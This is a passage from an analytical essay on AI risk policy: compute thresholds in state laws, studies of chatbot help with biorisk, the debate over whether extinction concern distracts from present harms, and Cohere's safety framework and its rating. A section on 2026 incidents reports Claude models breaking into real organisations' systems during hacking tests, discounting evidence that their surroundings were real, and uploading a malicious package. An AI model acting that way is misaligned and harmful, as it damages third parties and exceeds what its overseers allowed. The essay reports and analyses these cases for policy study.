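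Both laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two kinds of further training, towards the total. Heim and Koessler had advised against this because such training usually took about 1% of the computing used in the main run, and measuring it again after every change was awkward. Counting it addresses part of Hooker's objection, but the total still leaves out computing done after release.

Legislators moved away from her position on small models. New York's original act also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the amended version dropped that clause. An earlier draft of California's bill covered some models below the compute threshold, but its sponsors removed them to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The final text acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk"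 and may need another law.

California's technology department must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, which would be hard with a percentile threshold.

### Biorisk

The 2023 order had a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Hooker noted that one model had already exceeded it by a factor of six without seeming more dangerous than its predecessors. Developers could also avoid the rule by keeping biological data to less than half of the training data. In December 2024 the lab examined how good the evidence for the danger was.

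In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public research on two threat models. In one, a chatbot helps someone find information and plan an attack. In the other, a specialised AI tool for biologists helps someone design a more harmful agent. Peppin worked on policy at the lab, and the co-authors included Hooker and researchers from Stanford, MIT and several other institutions.

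Four studies had tested the chatbot threat model:

- Three groups of three or four students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might cause a pandemic. The study's authors were alarmed by the results, but nobody had checked what similar students could find with a search engine.
- The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, randomly assigned 45 people to plan an attack with the internet alone or with the internet and a language model. The plans made with a model did not score significantly higher.
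- OpenAI ran a similar comparison with 50 people who had doctorates in biology and 50 undergraduates, and also found no significant difference.
- Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model, but did not publish the sample size or enough detail for anyone to judge the result.

Peppin and colleagues were right to insist on comparing chatbots with the internet, because only the help a chatbot adds beyond what is already online matters. They also stressed that getting information is an early step. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, and no study had linked a chatbot's help with planning to success in the later steps. They judged the specialised tools too unreliable outside simulations, and too dependent on expert users and scarce data, to be much of a danger yet.

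The paper concluded that the models of the time did "not pose an immediate risk", but that it would be "irresponsible" to dismiss the possibility that AI could add to biorisk. The first conclusion is slightly firmer than the studies allow. A result that is not statistically significant could be due to chance, but the true effect could still be above zero, and an experiment with 45 people can easily miss a moderate effect. The paper also describes every study with an internet comparison as finding a non-significant increase, although it lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

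Developers became more cautious within months. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, including filters for a narrow range of questions about weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company had shown that its model could give such help, so the safeguards reflect uncertainty rather than an established danger.

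The system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report that accompanied the model, describes one of the trials behind Anthropic's decision. Small groups had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model without its safeguards scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. This difference was much larger than the 2024 studies had found, but the trial still compared only written plans.

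*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks over the summer of 2025 with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. About 5% of the people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Overall, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a hindrance and a large benefit.

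The two trials support the lab's argument that a better plan does not make someone able to carry it out. They also show that researchers can measure part of a future danger if they are willing to fund slow experiments with real people. But such results go out of date. The models on sale by late 2026 were far more capable than those tested, so researchers cannot assume that a finding of little benefit in 2025 still holds for them.

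### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In her 2024 essay, Hooker listed cyberattacks and loss of control among the "unknown risks" of developing AI further. Two years later, an accident provided some evidence about both.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Each test required a model to break into another machine and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake at an outside testing company had left it connected. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, which is normal in such tests. Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet.

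The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident of its own. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged that the models had behaved in a misaligned way, discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases. It was assessing its own product, but it also agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

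Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but that figure cannot be turned into a rate for ordinary use. Most earlier evidence about loss of control came from artificial experiments, while these break-ins had real victims. Hooker and Bengio could each find support in them. The harm depended on a faulty connection as well as on the model, which fits the lab's view that risk belongs to a whole system and that no count of FLOP can capture it. But the threat model still had missing steps in 2024, and by 2026 the threat had become real. Bengio had warned that this could happen to people who wait for complete evidence.

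California's reporting rules would probably not have covered the four cases. The law requires reports of loss of control only when it causes death or injury, and its other categories cover only similarly grave harm or a model that deceives its developer. A regulator who wants to learn from near misses would need a lower reporting threshold.

The incidents are evidence about catastrophic risk, because a model that can enter a company's systems by mistake might do serious damage in a hospital or power grid. They are very weak evidence about extinction. Claude was pursuing a goal its testers had set, in an exercise that called for hacking. None of the four break-ins demonstrated the combination of abilities needed for the takeover that Bengio fears.

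## Does concern about extinction draw effort away from present harms?

If the evidence about extinction is this weak, concern about it may take attention, money or regulation away from harms that people can already document. This is the distraction argument. In its 2024 primer for policymakers, Cohere Labs warned against giving priority to "hypothetical and un-evidenced risks". Hooker and Gomez had made versions of the argument earlier, as had many people with no connection to Cohere. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on risk in public debate, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive.

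The argument combines three factual claims. People who read about extinction might worry less about biased software, foundations and researchers might put less money and time into studying it, and lawmakers might not regulate it. Any one of these could be true without the others.

Critics are often vague about what they consider a distraction. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that Gomez used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. They find Bengio's terms just as loose. If "long-term risks" includes AI-assisted cyberattacks, some of the work Gomez called a distraction could protect people this year.

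### Public attention

The best evidence concerns what people worry about. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about its immediate dangers or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups.

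Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they rated all three.

The extinction headlines made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, belief that AI could cause present harms rose by 0.18 points. In the third, participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

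In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of comparisons, this difference just missed the usual cutoff for statistical significance (0.051, against 0.05). There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its data. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

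The design is good, but it tests a mild version of the worry. Participants saw five headlines once, whereas newspaper readers in 2023 saw such stories for months. Participants could also rate every risk highly, while an editor with limited space or a senator with limited time has to choose among them. Survey answers also can't show how a foundation sets its budget or how a parliament picks its bills.

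### Money and staff

There is much less evidence on this question. Swoboda and colleagues report that Google searches about AI ethics and related harms grew or held steady as talk of extinction spread, and that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding.

Some of the grants are public. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the foundation gave it $1.33 million over three years, a rise from about $114,000 a year to about $443,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

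These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but not much else. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the change in public debate. Interest in all AI topics also soared after ChatGPT appeared, and work on present harms might have attracted even more money if nobody had mentioned extinction. No one appears to have counted how many researchers moved from one kind of work to the other. The lab's survey of multilingual safety research documented a neglected subject, but it did not establish that existential risk had drawn researchers away.

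Critics also suspect that talk of all-powerful machines attracts investors. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear of AI. That seems right, since investors could see that ChatGPT was popular.

### Regulation

On legislation, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether politicians have concentrated on future systems, whether fear of extinction led them to do so, and whether they neglected present harms as a result. Their main example is California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Newsom objected, much as Hooker had, that the vetoed bill overlooked smaller, specialised models. Swoboda and colleagues also note that President Biden's executive order, best known in this debate for its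 compute threshold, dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses too.

The California example is out of date, because the state adopted SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, in 2025. But the state had already passed its deepfake laws, so SB 53 did not take their place. The European Union has also worked on both kinds of risk. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a chapter on large-scale risks from the most advanced models, and a separate code covers marking AI-generated content, which is meant to protect the public from deception. Cohere (2026) announced in July that it had signed both codes.

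Signs of a trade-off appear elsewhere. Most of the risk sessions at the 2023 UK summit dealt with catastrophic or existential risks. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings suit global problems, just as climate summits discuss warming rather than the loss of local habitats. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* left out bias and privacy, which is a clearer case of one subject displacing another, at least within one document.

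According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though its committee would not rule out catastrophe. The same paper argues that neither side of the debate has priorities that suit poorer countries well, and gives the example of misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate language models.

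Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported". They allow that some distraction is possible, for instance if regulators had to choose between cleaning biased training data and a measure aimed at preventing extinction. Their conclusion is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but much of their own evidence consists of single cases, and the distraction argument may still be true even if it lacks support. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute.

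### How Cohere ranks its own risks

A company that ranks harms by likelihood could make the opposite mistake and neglect rare, severe ones. Cohere's policy is a good place to check for this. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Cohere and other AI companies committed to publishing frontier safety frameworks.

Cohere (2025) announced its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework on 11 February with the words "We are not focused on speculative risks". In the document itself, Cohere starts from what its models can do and how attackers might target its systems, and then rates possible harms by likelihood and severity in business use. It gives four illustrations:

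| Possible harm | Use | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarising résumés for hiring managers | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Prompting a writing assistant for stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Prompting a model for code to use in a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

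Cohere rates discrimination as likely because a large body of research documents it, and as severe because an applicant can miss out on a job. It rates malware as unlikely because employers usually control what staff do with company software. It acknowledges that the same models would carry different risks in a consumer chatbot.

This method doesn't have to neglect rare disasters, since a very severe harm can outrank a likelier one, but other parts of Cohere's approach lead it to do so. Cohere says that it concentrates on risks with "a high likelihood of occurring", which excludes many rare harms before anyone considers their severity. The severity scale also stops at "very high". A crime against one child gets that rating, and a pandemic would too, even though it would affect millions of times as many people. The framework also gives no rule for weighing a low likelihood against a very high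 severity.

The low rating for malware also depends on controls that Cohere often cannot check. Customers can run its models on their own machines. Cohere then cannot see their data or computing environment and relies on them to watch for abuse.

The framework does discuss catastrophic risks, including nuclear and radiological weapons, biorisk, autonomy and self-replication, but says that research on them often lacks clear threat models or developed methods. It also says that existing biorisk research does not systematically compare language models with the internet. This claim is too strong, because the lab's own review, published two months earlier, had described trials by RAND and OpenAI that made this comparison.

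Cohere therefore decides whether a model is ready for release by testing for risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". Its "bright line" is that a new model must show no significant decline from the previous one in performance or security. This would catch a model that had become more toxic, but not necessarily one that had become much better at something dangerous, because that is a gain in ability rather than a decline. A new model with the same serious flaw as the previous one would also pass.

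The document is more thorough about ordinary security. It covers model theft, poisoned training data and "excessive agency" (giving an AI system more freedom to act than it should have). It also provides for outside security tests before major releases and tests in the languages Cohere's customers use. One of its examples of harm, a model that refuses to summarise résumés more often when they are not in English, is close to the lab's own concerns.

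Cohere's policy lacks capability thresholds, although METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists them as a common component of the twelve published policies, including Cohere's. A capability threshold describes an ability that would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards. Companies that set thresholds have not settled how much risk is too much, either, and METR (2025) notes that there is no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level".

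Cohere called the framework a first version and promised updates, but no later version appears to be public. Its position has still moved. In *Secure and responsible AI for Europe* (July 2025), Cohere said it would sign the EU's general-purpose AI code, and the European Commission lists it as a signatory. The code's safety chapter covers some risks that Cohere's framework sets aside. However, the AI Act's duties on such risks apply only to providers of models that the EU considers powerful enough to pose them, so Cohere's signature does not by itself mean that it now tests for loss of control.

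### A score of 8%

SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%, and Anthropic came first with 34%. The whole field did badly by this standard, since even a company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached only 54%.

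The scores are based on companies' documents, so a company with careful staff but a short policy scores poorly, while one that writes good promises and breaks them scores well. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the safety documentation its framework had led people to expect. A company also gets credit for having a process, whether or not the process works.

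A more fundamental problem is that the criteria treat catastrophic risk as central, which Cohere disputes. For chatbots, the main risks they cover are cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, so a company could test exhaustively for hiring discrimination and barely raise its score. Cohere scored 10% or less for justifying the risks it left out, although it was one of the few to give a reason. It also received the highest score of the twelve for how it prioritises likely and severe risks.

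That disagreement explains only part of the result. The total is the average of Cohere's scores in four areas, which were 7%, 5%, 12% and 7%. The last score is for governance, which includes internal audits, board oversight and protection for employees who report problems. A company needs these to prevent discrimination as much as to prevent a pandemic, and Cohere also ranked last in this area, where the median was 20%. Stelling and colleagues also criticise the framework for not specifying what evidence would lead Cohere to add the risks it excludes. Cohere could accept that criticism without changing its priorities.

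SaferAI had a conflict of interest in judging G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third on the list. It discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

### Who gains from each position

Cohere told the Senate in 2023 that fear of extinction was a convenient distraction for large companies. An opinion piece in Undark, an online science magazine, suggests it might be convenient because warning about a hypothetical threat costs a company far less than dealing with the harm its products already do. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that encouraging this fear would be a sensible strategy, because frightened voters and politicians tend to ask for more regulation. They add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Many of the people who signed the extinction statement were academics with no AI company to protect, so the charge may fit some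 executives but cannot explain the whole movement.

Cohere has a commercial interest in this question. Its framework says that it gives priority to the risks "most salient to enterprises", and enterprises are its customers. A bank that buys a model can face a lawsuit over discrimination or a fine for leaking data, so it will pay for protection against both. It has much less reason to pay for a study of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a smaller developer saves money if nobody requires such a study. A reseller also uses the framework as sales material, offering it to government agencies as a Cohere white paper. The Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (August 2025) announced an agreement for Cohere to help build the government's internal AI services.

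Commercial pressure can make products safer, and a demanding bank may insist on better tests than a regulator would. But this pressure works best when the failure harms the customer. The victims of malware written with a Cohere model would mostly be people who had never done business with Cohere or its customers, and they have no say in the contract. The *Memorandum of understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* provides only that the two sides "may" explore joint research on model risks with the UK AI Security Institute, which could look at harms of that sort.
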